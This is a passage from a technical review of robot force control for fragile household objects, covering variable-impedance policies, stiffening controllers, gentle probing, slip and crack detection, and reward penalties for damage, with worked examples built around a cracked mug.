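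The main benefit was lower force. The robot inserted a plug in 19 of 25 attempts, compared with 18 for an arm fixed at 1,000 N/m and 15 for one fixed at 200 N/m. In successful insertions, its sideways force averaged 4.4 N, compared with 11.9 N for the stiff arm and 7.8 N for the soft one. When wiping a whiteboard, however, even this robot's peak force averaged 43 N, which would damage many household objects, though not a whiteboard.

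### Reinforcement learning with a stated force limit

These policies don't take a force limit as an input. He and Deng (2026), in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, trained a policy that takes one. In simulation, it pushes a peg 30 mm into a tilted hole, with a limit between 6.5 and 9 N on the force along the hole. Sixty times a second, it outputs a small position correction, a speed of advance and a controller gain, which sets the stiffness. The controller clips the gain to an allowed range. The policy learns to stay within the force limit, but nothing enforces it.

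The policy completed 85.8% of insertions within the limit, compared with 50.1% for a controller with a fixed gain. Most of this improvement probably came from better motion rather than better stiffness. In the hardest conditions, the policy's success rate was 53 percentage points higher than the fixed controller's, and holding the policy's gain constant while leaving its motion free lowered that rate by only 14 points.

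Giving the policy the force limit as an input helped most when the limit was low. At 6.5 N, the policy succeeded in 36.9% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for a version trained without that input. The policy advances more slowly when the limit is lower, so a single policy could treat sound and suspect objects differently, provided something else supplies the right limit. It also needs a separate safeguard, because when He and Deng set the limit to 5.5 N, below the training range, the policy still completed most insertions but exceeded the limit in every one.

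### Choosing among actions by predicted force

A robot can also control force by choosing among the actions its policy proposes. In *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate force from how a gripper's flexible fingers bend in the wrist camera's image. The network's average error was 0.91 N, compared with 4.20 N for an estimate from motor current. They used the network's estimates to label 40 demonstrations of each task, then trained a diffusion policy to generate actions together with the forces those actions should produce.

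At each step, the robot draws 32 such pairs and takes the action whose predicted force is closest to a target taken from the demonstrations. Over 15 attempts per task, choosing actions this way instead of using the policy's first sample raised success from 46.7% to 86.7% for lifting an empty drinks can and from 0% to 73.3% for picking up a berry. A dented can or crushed berry counted as a failure, so these results are more relevant to fragile objects than most others in this area.

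The method can only choose among the actions the policy proposes. For one view of the can, the 32 predicted forces ranged from 4.45 to 6.36 N. A robot with a 4 N limit would have had no acceptable action, but the selection rule would still have picked the one at 4.45 N. A builder should add a rule that rejects every action above the limit, even if that leaves none. The robot also doesn't check the actual force during the grasp, so it can't correct a wrong prediction.

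### A language model proposes the stiffness

A vision-language model has general knowledge that could help with unfamiliar objects, but it is too slow to control contact directly. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) therefore divides the work between three layers. A vision-language-action (VLA) model chooses movements about three times a second. About once a second, the vision-language model, GPT-4o-mini, receives two camera images, the task description and the measured forces, and proposes a stiffness and damping for each axis. A controller running 1,000 times a second multiplies the proposed stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1, which falls when the measured force exceeds a safe threshold.

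The language model first decides whether the arm is moving freely, approaching, in contact or retreating. The instructions in its prompt are to use the highest stiffness in free motion and the lowest in contact, with less stiffness along the direction of motion than across it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system with three VLA models on eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg, opening drawers and putting a mug in a microwave. They ran the models first with their usual controllers and then with the adaptor. An attempt failed if the contact force exceeded 30 N three times in a row. The average success rate rose from 9.86% to 17.29%, and seven of the eight tasks improved. The highest success rate for any model on a single task rose from 54% to 76%. Many attempts without the adaptor failed because of excessive force, while most failures with it came from slips or small misalignments.

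The low baseline shows how badly these VLA models perform when hard contact counts as failure. The adaptor reduced that problem, but nearly five in six attempts still failed. It is also unclear how much the language model contributed, because the adaptor replaced the whole controller. A soft arm with one fixed stiffness might have done as well, but the experiment didn't test one. In tests on a real arm, forces stayed within limits while the robot pushed a 3 kg box and wiped a whiteboard, but Zhang and colleagues give no success rates.

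The fast loop doesn't strictly cap force either. If the language model proposes 1,000 N/m, the arm's stiffness never drops below 200 N/m, and at that stiffness a target 15 cm beyond the point of contact still produces 30 N. The cut-off is also five times the force the cracked mug can bear.

*Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, control of both the movements and a soft force limit. The model can choose a low limit while it searches for a socket and a higher one while it pushes the plug all the way in. A faster program splits each movement into small increments. If the force along an axis is above the limit, the program drops any part of an increment that would increase that force.

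On real arms, this system fully inserted connectors of 15 types in 136 of 150 attempts, with peak forces typically around 20 N. In simulation, it completed 95% of attempts at four contact tasks, with a typical peak of 9.7 N. When Shan and colleagues removed the soft limit and made the arm stiff, success fell to 62.5% and the peak rose to 28.6 N. This comparison is better evidence for the fast force checks than the CompliantVLA one, because the language model stayed the same.

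They also tested the CompliantVLA approach on six simulated tasks without a force cut-off. It succeeded in 43.3% of attempts, while π0.5, a VLA model that receives no force readings, succeeded in 46.7%, so using a language model to set stiffness gave no clear advantage on these tasks. Contact Harness succeeded in 96.7% but was very slow. Its real connector insertions took over six minutes on average, with about 16 seconds between decisions.

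The table compares what these methods receive, what they control and what they lack when an object is new.

| Method | Inputs | Outputs | Update rate | Missing for a new object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written schedule | Task phase, contact signal | Stiffness for each phase | At phase changes | Anything the engineer didn't foresee |
| Huang and colleagues | Policy's internal state, arm pose, force | Position correction, reference force, stiffness directions | Every control cycle | Whether it can take the demonstrated force |
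| Khalil and colleagues | Wrist camera, recent poses | Pose, stiffness in three dimensions | In short sequences | Contact forces and hidden contacts |
| Zanetti and colleagues | Two cameras, arm state, force | Pose, grip, stiffness along the motion | 50 Hz | Whether resistance is normal or a sign of danger |
| He and Deng | Geometry, contact force, force limit | Position correction, speed, gain | 60 Hz | The correct limit, and friction |
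| Chen and colleagues | Two cameras, arm state | One of 32 sampled actions | Every policy step | The right target force and the actual force |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two images, instruction, force | Stiffness and damping per axis | About 1 Hz, scaled at 1,000 Hz | Weakness that leaves no visible or contextual clue |
| Shan and colleagues | Cameras, force, touch where fitted, arm pose | Short movements, soft force limit | Every several seconds | A measured damage threshold |

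None of these methods measures the damage threshold. At best, they can respect a force limit that comes from the robot's prior.

### When the object resists

When an object resists more than expected, the robot can yield or push harder. Yielding is more common. CompliantVLA-adaptor softens the arm as the force rises. He and Deng's policy slows down when friction is high. This works within its training range, but at a friction coefficient of 1.25, which is beyond that range, the policy completed only 14.9% of insertions within the limit.

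Some tasks can't succeed that way, because overcoming the resistance is the task. Cufino, Mariniello and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance*, built a controller that pushes harder when the arm gets stuck. It works beneath an unmodified policy and needs no force sensor. The policy outputs eight velocity commands at a time, covering 0.4 seconds, and the controller takes their average as the intended direction. It then compares the commanded speed in that direction with the actual speed and switches between four modes:

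- In nominal mode, the arm keeps its usual stiffness. The controller leaves this mode if the arm moves at less than a quarter of the commanded speed for 0.4 seconds.
- In stiffening mode, the controller raises the stiffness along the intended direction only. The stiffness rises faster when the arm is further below the commanded speed.
- In holding mode, which starts once the arm exceeds half the commanded speed, the controller keeps the added stiffness. Dropping it at once could let the arm get stuck again.
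- In release mode, the controller gradually removes the added stiffness. This mode starts when the arm has been moving freely and the policy then stops commanding motion in that direction for 1.2 seconds.

If the arm gets stuck again during holding or release, the controller returns to stiffening mode and continues from the current stiffness.

This stiffening could add energy in two ways. Turning the stiff direction while the virtual spring is stretched would add energy, so the controller keeps the direction fixed until the added stiffness is gone. Raising the stiffness also adds energy, which the controller draws from an energy tank. The tank started with 3 J and never fell below 1.88 J in the experiments, so it never stopped the stiffening. Cufino and colleagues attribute this to the slow ramp, which takes at least 7.5 seconds to reach full stiffness.

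The tests involved unscrewing a bottle cap and pushing a metal nut along a groove, each at six levels of resistance. The policy's training demonstrations covered only the four lowest levels. The ordinary controller succeeded in 52% of 60 attempts, and the new one in 90% of 60. At the two highest levels, the ordinary controller failed every time, while the new one succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts. In 28 of the ordinary controller's 29 failures, the same detection method had detected that the arm was stuck, so the problem was too little force rather than missing information.

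Cufino and colleagues also compared the new controller with an arm that was stiff in every direction, with both pushing the nut at the highest resistance. Perpendicular to the intended direction, the new controller's peak force was typically 18.3 N, 61% lower than the stiff arm's 47.5 N, and its worst case was 21 N, compared with 107 N. Along the intended direction the difference was much smaller, 62 N against 75 N, so directional stiffening protects objects beside the path much better than objects in it.

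This is the opposite of the CompliantVLA prompt, which makes the arm softer along the direction of motion. Softness along the motion limits the force on an obstacle straight ahead, while softness across it helps a slightly misaligned plug slide into place without jamming. The better choice depends on in which direction the robot is more likely to do damage.

### A stuck lid and a blocked drawer

Suppose a robot needs 40 N to pull a tight lid off a plastic tub. Later it has to open a drawer, but a tall glass inside has tipped and caught against the cabinet frame, and the glass would break at 25 N. In both cases the hand stops, the policy keeps commanding motion, and the force rises.

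A robot that yields, with a stiffness of 200 N/m and position error capped at 5 cm, pulls with at most 10 N, which is too little to break the glass or remove the lid.

Now suppose the robot adds the stiffening controller, with the settings Cufino and colleagues used for the metal nut. The target moves ahead at 2.6 cm/s, and after 0.4 seconds the stiffness starts rising by 267 N/m per second. Ignoring damping, the pull reaches 40 N after about 2.6 seconds and the lid comes off. In the drawer, the pull reaches 25 N after about 1.7 seconds and the glass breaks. If neither the lid nor the glass gave way, the force could eventually reach 110 N, because the maximum stiffness depends on what the arm can control stably, not on what the object can bear.

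The controller would probably also treat breaking the glass as a success, because once the glass shatters, the drawer starts moving and the controller switches to holding mode, just as it does when the lid comes off. Progress is evidence that the resistance has gone, but not that removing it was safe. Cufino and colleagues state that their method does not support tasks with unmodelled obstacles, and suggest that a higher-level system could decide when to push and when to yield.

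To make that decision, the robot can use evidence that the stiffening controller doesn't. Tight lids are normal, but most drawers slide easily, so a drawer that moves freely for 10 cm and then stops has probably hit something. Pushing the drawer back slightly can help distinguish an obstacle from friction, because friction resists motion in both directions while an obstacle usually blocks only one. The robot can also look into the gap and, if a glass might still be in the way, ask the owner.

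A language model could weigh these clues, but slowly. Contact Harness took about 16 seconds between decisions, long enough for the stiffening controller to reach full stiffness, so the robot should stop increasing the force while it waits for the model's answer.

### A procedure for escalation

A robot that may need to push harder could follow these steps.

1. Set a force cap before increasing the stiffness. The cap should come from the force limit for the weakest thing the robot might plausibly be loading, which in a drawer may be the contents rather than the handle. It applies to the total force, whatever the stiffness.
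2. Set an energy cap. The virtual spring should never store enough energy to make the hand dangerous if the resistance suddenly gives way.
3. Increase the force slowly in the intended direction and check for progress. If the object starts moving steadily, hold the force. If it jumps or makes a cracking sound, reduce the force and look before continuing.
4. Stop if the robot reaches either cap or a time limit without progress. Lower the force first, then leave the object alone or ask a person.

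For the tub, the robot might set a force cap of 60 N, which is above the 40 N the lid needs. For a drawer that may contain glasses, the cap might be 10 N, so the robot would yield and then ask, without pushing harder first.

The energy stored in the virtual spring depends on its stiffness as well as the force. A 40 N pull at 800 N/m stores 1 J. If the lid suddenly comes off and all this energy goes into a 4 kg hand, the hand reaches 0.71 m/s. At 2,000 N/m, the same pull stores only 0.4 J and the hand reaches 0.45 m/s. For a given force, a stiffer spring is therefore safer when the resistance gives way, because it stretches less and stores less energy.

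It may still not be safe enough. If the hand must not exceed 0.2 m/s near other objects, the spring can store at most 0.08 J. At 2,000 N/m, that limits the pull to 18 N, less than half of what the lid needs. The robot could clear the space around the tub, or its fast controller could cut the pull as soon as the hand moves faster than its target. The hand would take about 70 ms to reach full speed, so a controller that runs every millisecond has time to react.

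This cap is still needed with an energy tank, because the tank limits only the energy that changes in stiffness add. The spring also gains energy when the target moves further ahead of a stuck hand. Cufino and colleagues limit this second source by capping the position error at 5 cm. At their maximum added stiffness of 2,000 N/m, the added spring could still store 2.5 J, enough to accelerate a 4 kg hand forward to 1.1 m/s.

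Stopping also requires a change to their controller. If the policy stops commanding motion while the arm still meets resistance, the added stiffness remains. That makes sense if the policy is about to try again. But if the robot stops trying to open the drawer, it has to remove the added stiffness and reset its target position to the hand's current position, or it will keep pulling on the glass while it waits for help. It can then report how hard it pulled and how far the drawer moved. If the owner says the drawer contains only towels, the robot can raise the cap and try again.

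## Probing gently and reading the response

A probe is a contact made partly to learn about the object. Before carrying the mug, a robot can touch it, squeeze it lightly and raise it a millimetre off the counter. Each contact can reveal something that an image can't, but also puts force on the mug. The robot should therefore begin with the gentlest contact and continue only if it finds no reason to stop in the readings.

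### The steps of a gentle probe

The table sets out a probe for the 0.3 kg mug, with forces per finger.

| Step | Measurement | What it reveals | Grip | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch | Force on each finger, gripper opening | Width and position | 0.6 N | Only one finger makes contact, or the width is wrong |
| Small squeeze | Force and finger movement | Stiffness | 1.5 N | The mug softens or crackles |
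| Slight upward pull | Sideways load on the fingers | Friction | 1.5 N | The fingers slide |
| Partial lift | Sideways load, height | Weight, and so whether the mug is full | 2.9 N if empty | The grip reaches the force limit |
| Slip check | Vibration, sideways load | Whether the grip holds | Unchanged | The mug slips: lower it, then tighten |
| Commit or withdraw | Sideways load | When the counter carries the mug again | As needed | The planned movement needs more than the force limit |

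Under the running example's prior, no mug breaks below 2 N, so the first three steps carry no risk. Lifting the empty mug at 2.9 N breaks 0.45% of mugs.

The sensor limits how light the first touch can be. Pavlic and colleagues start each grasp at 0.6 N, a minimum they chose to stay above the sensor noise. A noisier sensor needs a firmer first touch, which may be too much for a very weak object.

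The upward pull measures friction while the counter still supports the mug. At a grip of 1.5 N, the two fingers together can pull upward with at most 3μ newtons before they slide. If they slide at a pull of 1.5 N, μ is 0.5. If they haven't slid when the robot stops pulling, the test gives only a lower bound on μ.

Once the mug leaves the counter, the load on the fingers equals its weight, which is 2.9 N when empty and 5.4 N with 0.25 kg of tea. The robot can then use this load to calculate how much grip force the planned movement will need before it starts.

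The partial lift should be very low. If the mug falls 5 mm onto a counter with a contact stiffness of 10,000 N/m, the force on its base peaks at about 20 N, including its weight. After a 1 mm fall, the peak is 11 N, and a folded towel with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m reduces it to 7 N. These are upper bounds, because a mug sliding between two fingers falls more slowly than it would in free fall.

The robot must also withdraw carefully, letting go only once the counter is supporting the mug. *TacGooseBumps (TacGB)* (2026) tested this with raw eggs, using a load sensor under the egg cup that the policy could not read. Policies with and without an added layer for sensing sideways load both placed the egg successfully in all 25 trials, but the added layer made the robot wait for stable support before releasing the egg.

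### Estimating stiffness

To estimate stiffness, the robot divides the extra force in a squeeze by the distance the fingers moved:

k = ΔF / Δx.

This estimate is unreliable for hard objects because the fingers move so little. If the contact stiffness is 10,000 N/m, an extra 1.25 N moves the fingers only 0.125 mm. A position error of 0.05 mm in either direction could then put the estimate anywhere from 7,100 to 16,700 N/m.

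The fingers' padding compresses too. Pad and object act as two springs in series, so

1/k_measured = 1/k_pad + 1/k_object.

With a 4,000 N/m pad, an object with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m measures about 3,700 N/m, and one with a stiffness of 1,000,000 N/m measures about 3,980 N/m. The second object is twenty times as stiff, but the robot can barely tell them apart.

Measured stiffness also depends on the shape of the contact. Han (2026), in *Tactile Sensing-based Secure and Gentle Grasping of Unknown Objects*, measured one cylinder's stiffness as 3,331 N/m with a line contact, 2,040 N/m with a surface contact and 1,375 N/m with a point contact.

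A rough stiffness estimate still helps the robot choose how fast to close the gripper, because the fingers should move in smaller steps on a stiffer object.

### Detecting slip

When the fingers slide, the object stops following the hand, the sideways load stops growing, and the rubbing causes vibration. Piezoelectric sensors, which generate an electric charge when deformed, respond well to vibration. But Luo and colleagues note that the sensors' signal decays under steady pressure, so these sensors can't measure a constant grip.

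Wang, Kamat and Bhansali (2026), in *SAFE*, mounted two piezoelectric films on one soft finger of a gripper. The sensing hardware cost about $84. About 104 times a second, a classifier labels the last half-second of vibration, motor current and finger position as normal, slip or fracture. On grasps left out of training, it detected slip in 91% of the half-second windows that contained it, and 92% of its slip alarms were correct. *FORTE* (2025), which also uses soft fingers, reports a slip-detection accuracy of 97% with no false alarms.

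The robot in the *SAFE* experiments closes gently and tries a small lift. If the object slips, the robot loosens its grip slightly, returns to its pre-lift position, and closes again with 1.2 times the previous motor current. It aborts if the classifier reports a fracture while the gripper is closing again.

This routine succeeded in 91.3% of 46 trials with five kinds of object, compared with 71.7% for a fixed weak grip and 60.9% for a fixed strong one. The routine and the weak grip both lifted all ten eggshells intact, while the strong grip broke all ten. But probing helped with soap bottles, where the routine succeeded in seven of eight trials and the weak grip in none.

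If grip force grew by the same factor of 1.2, a robot starting at 1.5 N would have to grip the empty mug five times, the last time at 3.1 N, to reach the 2.9 N the mug needs. A soap-coated beaker in the experiments took 13 test lifts. Tightening without letting go would avoid this repeated loading.

Pavlic and colleagues' controller tightens the grip as the sideways load grows, before any slip occurs. Its two gains together add 6 N to the commanded grip for every newton of sideways load on a finger. Two fingers holding the empty mug each carry about 1.5 N, so the commanded grip would reach 9.4 N. That grip would hold even a very slippery mug, but it would break 3.7% of mugs in the running example, about eight times as many as the 2.9 N grip.

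### Signs of yielding and cracking

Tofu softens just before it breaks, so a robot can stop when the slope of force against movement falls well below its earlier value. *Microstructural features governing fracture of a two-dimensional amorphous solid* (2024) notes that stress drops suddenly in brittle materials, so the slope gives little or no warning before a mug breaks.

Robots can learn such signs from objects that break. In *Learning by Breaking*, Ishikawa, Hamaya and colleagues (2022) tried to anticipate fractures in fragile food so that a robot could avoid irreversible damage. In follow-up work described by Wang and colleagues, a robot trained on reusable stand-ins that it could break repeatedly, then applied what it learned to food.

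The sensor has to be close enough to the contact to detect signs that an object is fragile or breaking. *Learning Bimanual Scooping Policies for Food Acquisition* (2022) recorded the forces on a tool while a robot scooped grapes, strawberries and tofu, with three trials of each. The readings did not distinguish fragile food from robust food or show when something broke, possibly because the tool was also scraping the plate, so the robot used vision for both judgments.

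For brittle objects, sound is more promising. Wang and colleagues cite materials tests in which high-frequency vibrations appeared before a material yielded, and bursts occurred as cracks formed and grew. Their own classifier, trained on eggshells and potato chips, recognised 90% of the half-second windows that contained fracture, and 81% of its fracture alarms were correct. Without the vibration sensors, a score combining these two measures fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

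These detection rates are for cracks that had already begun, so the method gives no warning before a crack starts. Wang and colleagues present it as a way to stop a crack from spreading and leave predicting cracks to future work. Stopping may limit the damage to an eggshell, which breaks progressively, but is less likely to help with a potato chip, which breaks at once.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where fractures would be rarer than in the data. The classifier labelled 5.7% of normal windows as fracture, and a fifth of all windows in the data contained a fracture. If only one window in a hundred did, only about 14% of fracture alarms would be correct. A robot should therefore respond to a single alarm by holding its force steady and checking again, and abandon the lift only if other evidence also indicates a fracture.

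An early warning sign is useful only if the force rises slowly enough for the robot to stop in time. Suppose the mug crackles when the force is 0.2 N below its breaking point, and the robot takes half a second to recognise the sound and stop. The force can then rise by at most 0.4 N per second, so reaching 2.9 N takes just over seven seconds.

### A probing method for unknown objects

Han's method, published in October 2026, combines several of these measurements. It uses no camera and no prior information about the object, except that the object is already between the fingers. Each finger has one inexpensive force sensor under a soft pad. The robot then follows this routine:

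1. It closes the gripper slowly until both sensors read at least 1.25 N, and records the object's width.
2. It squeezes several times at multiples of the contact force, and stops early if the object deforms too much. The average ratio of added force to movement gives the stiffness κ.
3. It sets an initial grip that increases with κ and lifts the object.
4. It lowers the grip in steps of 2% until the measured force drops below 75% of the commanded force, which counts as slip. It tightens at once, repeats the test and takes the average slip force as the lower bound.
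5. It calculates a provisional upper bound, then raises the grip towards it in steps of 2%. If the measured force again falls below 75% of the command, the object is yielding, and that force becomes the upper bound.

The initial grip in step 3 is

F = F_c + (κ − κ_min)(F_max − F_c) / (κ_max − κ_min),

where F_c is the contact force. Han set F_max to 5 N, κ_min to 200 N/m and κ_max to 4,000 N/m. The softest objects therefore get the contact force of about 1.25 N and the stiffest get 5 N.

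After finding the bounds, the robot varies its grip for 25 seconds to learn a model of how force depends on finger position. A controller then uses this model to choose movements that should keep the force between the bounds, with a margin for uncertainty. With an aluminium block, this controller's largest force error stayed below 0.5 N, compared with 1 N for a standard controller.

Han tested the routine on 17 objects, from a 0.2 g maple seed to a 798.5 g copper block. The table gives some of the results.

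| Object | Measured stiffness | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tofu | 20 N/m | 0.5 N | 1.3 N |
| Blueberry | 118 N/m | 0.8 N | 1.9 N |
| Business card | 886 N/m | 0.8 N | 2.6 N |
| Chip | 1,487 N/m | 1.0 N | 3.8 N |
| Rock | 2,515 N/m | 1.1 N | 4.3 N |
| Aluminium block | 3,113 N/m | 1.8 N | 7.1 N |

The upper-bound check clearly helped with weak objects. The provisional bound for tofu was 2 N, and the tofu collapsed in trials without the check. The check lowered the bound from 8 N to 2.6 N for the business card and to 4 N for the maple seed.

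But the check finds the upper bound by starting to exceed it, which left the card slightly bent and the tofu and marshmallow with small dents on release. An upper bound also doesn't always mean the object was about to fail. If the object never yields, the robot keeps the provisional bound, so a rock gets a limit of only a few newtons.

Han reports forces and force errors but no overall success rate, so the method is hard to compare with others. The sensor can also be off by up to 0.5 N during a firm grip and about 1 N during fast changes, which is large compared with the 0.8 N gap between the tofu's bounds.

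### Testing the stiffness rule on an eggshell and a cracked mug

The rule in step 3 assumes that stiffer objects can bear more force. Han's objects include some brittle ones, but no eggshell or cracked ceramic, where this assumption is most likely to fail.

If an eggshell's measured stiffness is 3,700 N/m, close to that of the pads, the rule gives an initial grip of 4.7 N. That would probably be safe when pressing on the outside of a dome, where Liu, Jiang and Wang's half eggshells broke at 49 N, but not on the inside, where they broke at 2.6 N. If a robot picks up half a shell by its rim, with one finger inside, the initial grip could break it, and a squeeze at three times the contact force could break it even sooner. Yet holding a 4 g shell takes only about 0.04 N per finger at a friction coefficient of 0.5.

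A sound mug and a cracked one would measure nearly the same and get almost the same grip. At 4.7 N, 1.35% of mugs in the running example break, three times as many as at the needed 2.9 N. The robot loosens its grip only after the lift, when those mugs have already broken.

The upper-bound check is worse. If the provisional bound is 8 N, as it was for the card and the seed, raising the grip to 8 N breaks 3% of all mugs, nearly seven times as many as lifting them at 2.9 N. A brittle wall is unlikely to yield before it breaks, so the robot would find the bound when the mug broke.

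Fracture mechanics explains what the stiffness measurement leaves out. Agrawal and Lucas, in *The mechanics of the first bite*, analyse how front teeth crack food that deforms elastically. In their theory, roughly,

σ√c = √(E·R),

where σ is the stress at which a crack starts, c is the length of the notch it starts from, E is the elastic modulus and R is the toughness, the energy needed to extend a crack by a unit of area. A crack in a mug leaves E and R unchanged but increases c. If the largest flaw in a sound wall is 0.02 mm long and the crack is 8 mm long, c is 400 times as large and σ is 20 times lower. Scaled in the same way, the sound mug's 200 N threshold would fall to 10 N.

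The simplest fix is to use stiffness only to choose the closing speed. The robot starts with the lightest grip its sensors can measure and tightens when the object slips, up to a force limit set by the prior. The soap-bottle and eggshell results suggest that the same routine can handle both heavy and delicate objects.

The upper-bound check should stop at the force the task will need. For an empty mug carried slowly, that is about 2.9 N, so there is nothing further to check. The check is still worthwhile if the robot may later have to tighten its grip on tofu or thin card, which yield measurably before they fail.

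The robot could also check for the crack directly. *Active Acoustic Sensing for Robot Manipulation* (2023) describes a gripper that sends vibrations into an object through one finger and records them with a contact microphone on the other. A crack might change the recording, much as a cracked mug sounds dull when someone taps it. But the recording also depends on how the fingers touch the object, so the robot would need recordings of intact and cracked mugs held in many ways. A short crack may still change the sound too little to detect.

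### How a policy learns to probe

An engineer can program a probe by hand, but a policy can also learn one if it first has memory. A policy that acts only on the current image and force reading can squeeze the mug but can't use the result a second later. To combine information from several contacts, the policy can use a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of the past, or a transformer that takes recent readings as input.

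Training in simulation often uses a teacher policy that receives hidden properties such as mass, friction and damage threshold. A student policy that receives only ordinary sensor readings learns to copy the teacher's actions. This teaches the student to infer hidden properties from whatever contacts occur, but not necessarily to seek informative contacts. The teacher is given the hidden properties, so it never probes, and the student has no probing to copy. Further training by trial and error, with the hidden properties withheld, can teach the student to probe.

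The training signal can also come from sound. *Learning Gentle Grasping Using Vision, Sound, and Touch* (2025) used a toy that makes a noise when a robot grips it too hard. The robot chose its grasps from vision and touch, and the noise showed whether each one had been gentle. A robot can fail many times this way without breaking anything, but most household objects don't make a noise before they break.

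Another approach rewards the robot for information gain, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty, measured as entropy in bits. *Gaussian Process-Based Active Exploration Strategies in Vision and Touch* (Choi, 2024) describes a robot that estimates an object's surface from camera images, calculates where the estimate is least certain and touches the object there.

Such a reward would encourage breakage if it were used to test for fragility. In the running example, a 12 N squeeze would reveal for certain whether a mug is cracked, because it would break every cracked one. It would provide about 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 0.04 bits for a 2.9 N squeeze. A robot rewarded only for information would therefore choose the 12 N squeeze, so the reward also has to penalize damage.

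Planning over beliefs avoids this problem by valuing information only for the decisions it improves. Suppose a tap test detects 80% of cracked mugs and gives a false alarm on 5% of uncracked ones. A clear sound lowers the probability of a crack from 5% to 1.1%, and a dull one raises it to 46%. The slow rise in force described earlier breaks a fifth of cracked mugs, so lifting after a dull sound has a 9% chance of breaking the mug.

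If the mug is worth $10 and leaving it behind costs 20 cents, the robot should leave it after a dull sound. The average cost per mug then falls from 10 cents to about 4, so the tap is worth up to 6 cents of the robot's time. If the mug is worth only $1, the robot should lift it even after a dull sound, so the tap is worth nothing.

The same calculation explains why a policy may never learn to probe. If every mug in training that looks the same also has the same mass, friction and strength, the image already determines the best grip. A probe takes time and can't change the decision, so training removes it. Probing would also be useless if the hidden differences never changed the best action, or if the reward didn't penalize damage.

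General models can write probes without learning them through trial and error in simulation. In *FORCA*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 write robot programs that read a wrist force sensor. After each run, the model used the force record and images to revise the program. One program touched a transparent drawer knob at three places to locate it before grasping. It opened the drawer in all ten trials, compared with four for a version without force data. For a door handle, there were ten successes with force data and one without.

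The model also saved what it had learned as code. When the researchers replaced a 62 g cube with a 664 g cylinder, the saved program needed only a few more attempts to knock the cylinder into the target area. These probes, limited to 30 N of force, found positions and adapted motions but did not test the object for weakness.

### GPT-6 Astra acting from vision and touch

*GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a general model can use touch without special training. GPT-6 Astra received camera images, the robot's state, parts of one to three successful demonstrations, and pictures from simulated touch sensors showing how the surface of each finger deforms. It then chose how to move the arm and gripper.

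The tests covered 19 simulated tasks from two benchmarks, with ten scenes for all but one task. The table compares average success rates.

| Benchmark | Best specialist policy | Astra, vision only | Astra, vision and touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniVTAC, 8 tasks | 70.9% | 76.3% | 93.8% |
| OpenViTac, 11 tasks | 68.7% | 80.6% | 81.8% |

The specialist results are previously published figures, while Astra attempted only a tenth of the scenes. The gap on UniVTAC is nevertheless large.

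In the hardness test, the model had to sort a block as hard or soft. Adding touch raised success from seven of ten scenes to nine, a difference that could be due to chance. In one successful attempt, the model lifted the block, loosened its grip slightly, and tightened it again when the block began to slip. It then matched the sharp contact edge in the touch image to the demonstration with a hard block, and sorted the block correctly.

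This was a probe because the model changed the contact to get better evidence, then recovered from the slip that change caused. On a physical robot, a faster controller would have to catch the block, because the model's median response time with touch was 14 seconds, and a slipping object could fall in that time.

Astra was also careful with a fragile chip. When only one finger touched the chip, the model closed the fingers in smaller steps and moved the hand sideways by 0.5 mm. Once both fingers touched, it stopped tightening and tested the grip with a gentle lift. It succeeded in all ten scenes, but it also succeeded in all ten without touch sensing. The researchers had relaxed the benchmark's success criteria for this task, though the chip still had to stay intact.

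The model was less reliable at judging weight. Touch lowered its success from 50% to 40% when sorting blocks by weight, and from 70% to 50% when finding an empty can. In one failed attempt, it compared the cans so many times that it had used 370 of its 400 allowed actions when it chose the right one, and it ran out of actions before moving the can. A probing policy therefore needs a limit on time as well as force.

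Some tasks designed to require touch could be done without it. Astra sorted objects by roughness without touch images because the camera showed their ridges and texture. Yang and colleagues call for harder tests with objects that look identical but differ in mass, friction, stiffness or internal constraints. To test for hidden fragility, the objects would also need to differ in how much force damages them, since a cracked mug can match a sound one in every other property.

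## Training policies to be gentle

If the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on whether a mug reaches the shelf, the robot gets the same reward for slamming the mug down as for setting it down softly. To train a gentle policy, the builder has to decide what counts as rough contact and penalize it in the reward.

### What to penalise

In their survey of safe learning, Zhang and colleagues describe force safety as limits over time on a force's size, rate of change and impulse (force multiplied by time). A builder can also penalise stress inside the object, estimated damage, or any lasting change to the surroundings.

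These measures can rank the same behaviours in opposite orders. Suppose a robot grips mugs from the running example for ten seconds each, with a force limit of 5 N.

| Grip | Mean force | Peak force | Total excess over 5 N | Mugs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 4 N | 4.0 N | 4 N | 0 | 1% |
| Steady 5.1 N | 5.1 N | 5.1 N | 1.0 N·s | 1.55% |
| 3 N with a 30 ms spike to 20 N | 3.05 N | 20 N | 0.45 N·s | 5% |

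A penalty on mean force would favour the grip with the spike, even though that grip breaks every cracked mug. Adding up the excess over the limit works better, but it still penalises the steady 5.1 N grip more than the one with the spike. Of these three measures, only peak force ranks the grips by how many mugs they break.

Impulse can be similarly misleading. Stopping a 4 kg hand moving at 0.1 m/s takes 0.4 N·s with or without padding, so a penalty on impulse would be the same in both cases, even though padding cut the peak force from 20 N to about 6 N in the earlier example.

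A single noisy reading can determine peak force, so a builder can use a high percentile of the readings instead, as Ikemura and colleagues do for stress in their finger-design study. But a percentile taken over time can hide a short spike. Ignoring the highest 2.5% of readings in a ten-second grip would discard 250 ms of data, including all of a 30 ms spike.

If the damage threshold is fixed, only a new record force can break the object, so the penalty can apply to new records alone. Let M_t be the highest force so far and F the prior's probability that the threshold lies below a given force. The cost at step t is then

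B × [F(M_t) − F(M_{t−1})],

where B is the cost of a breakage. Over the whole grip these charges add up to B times the chance of breaking the mug. The policy also receives the charge at the moment it raises the force, which makes the cause easier to learn.

### A penalty or a budget

The simplest gentle objective subtracts a cost c_t from the task reward r_t at each step:

r′_t = r_t − w c_t.

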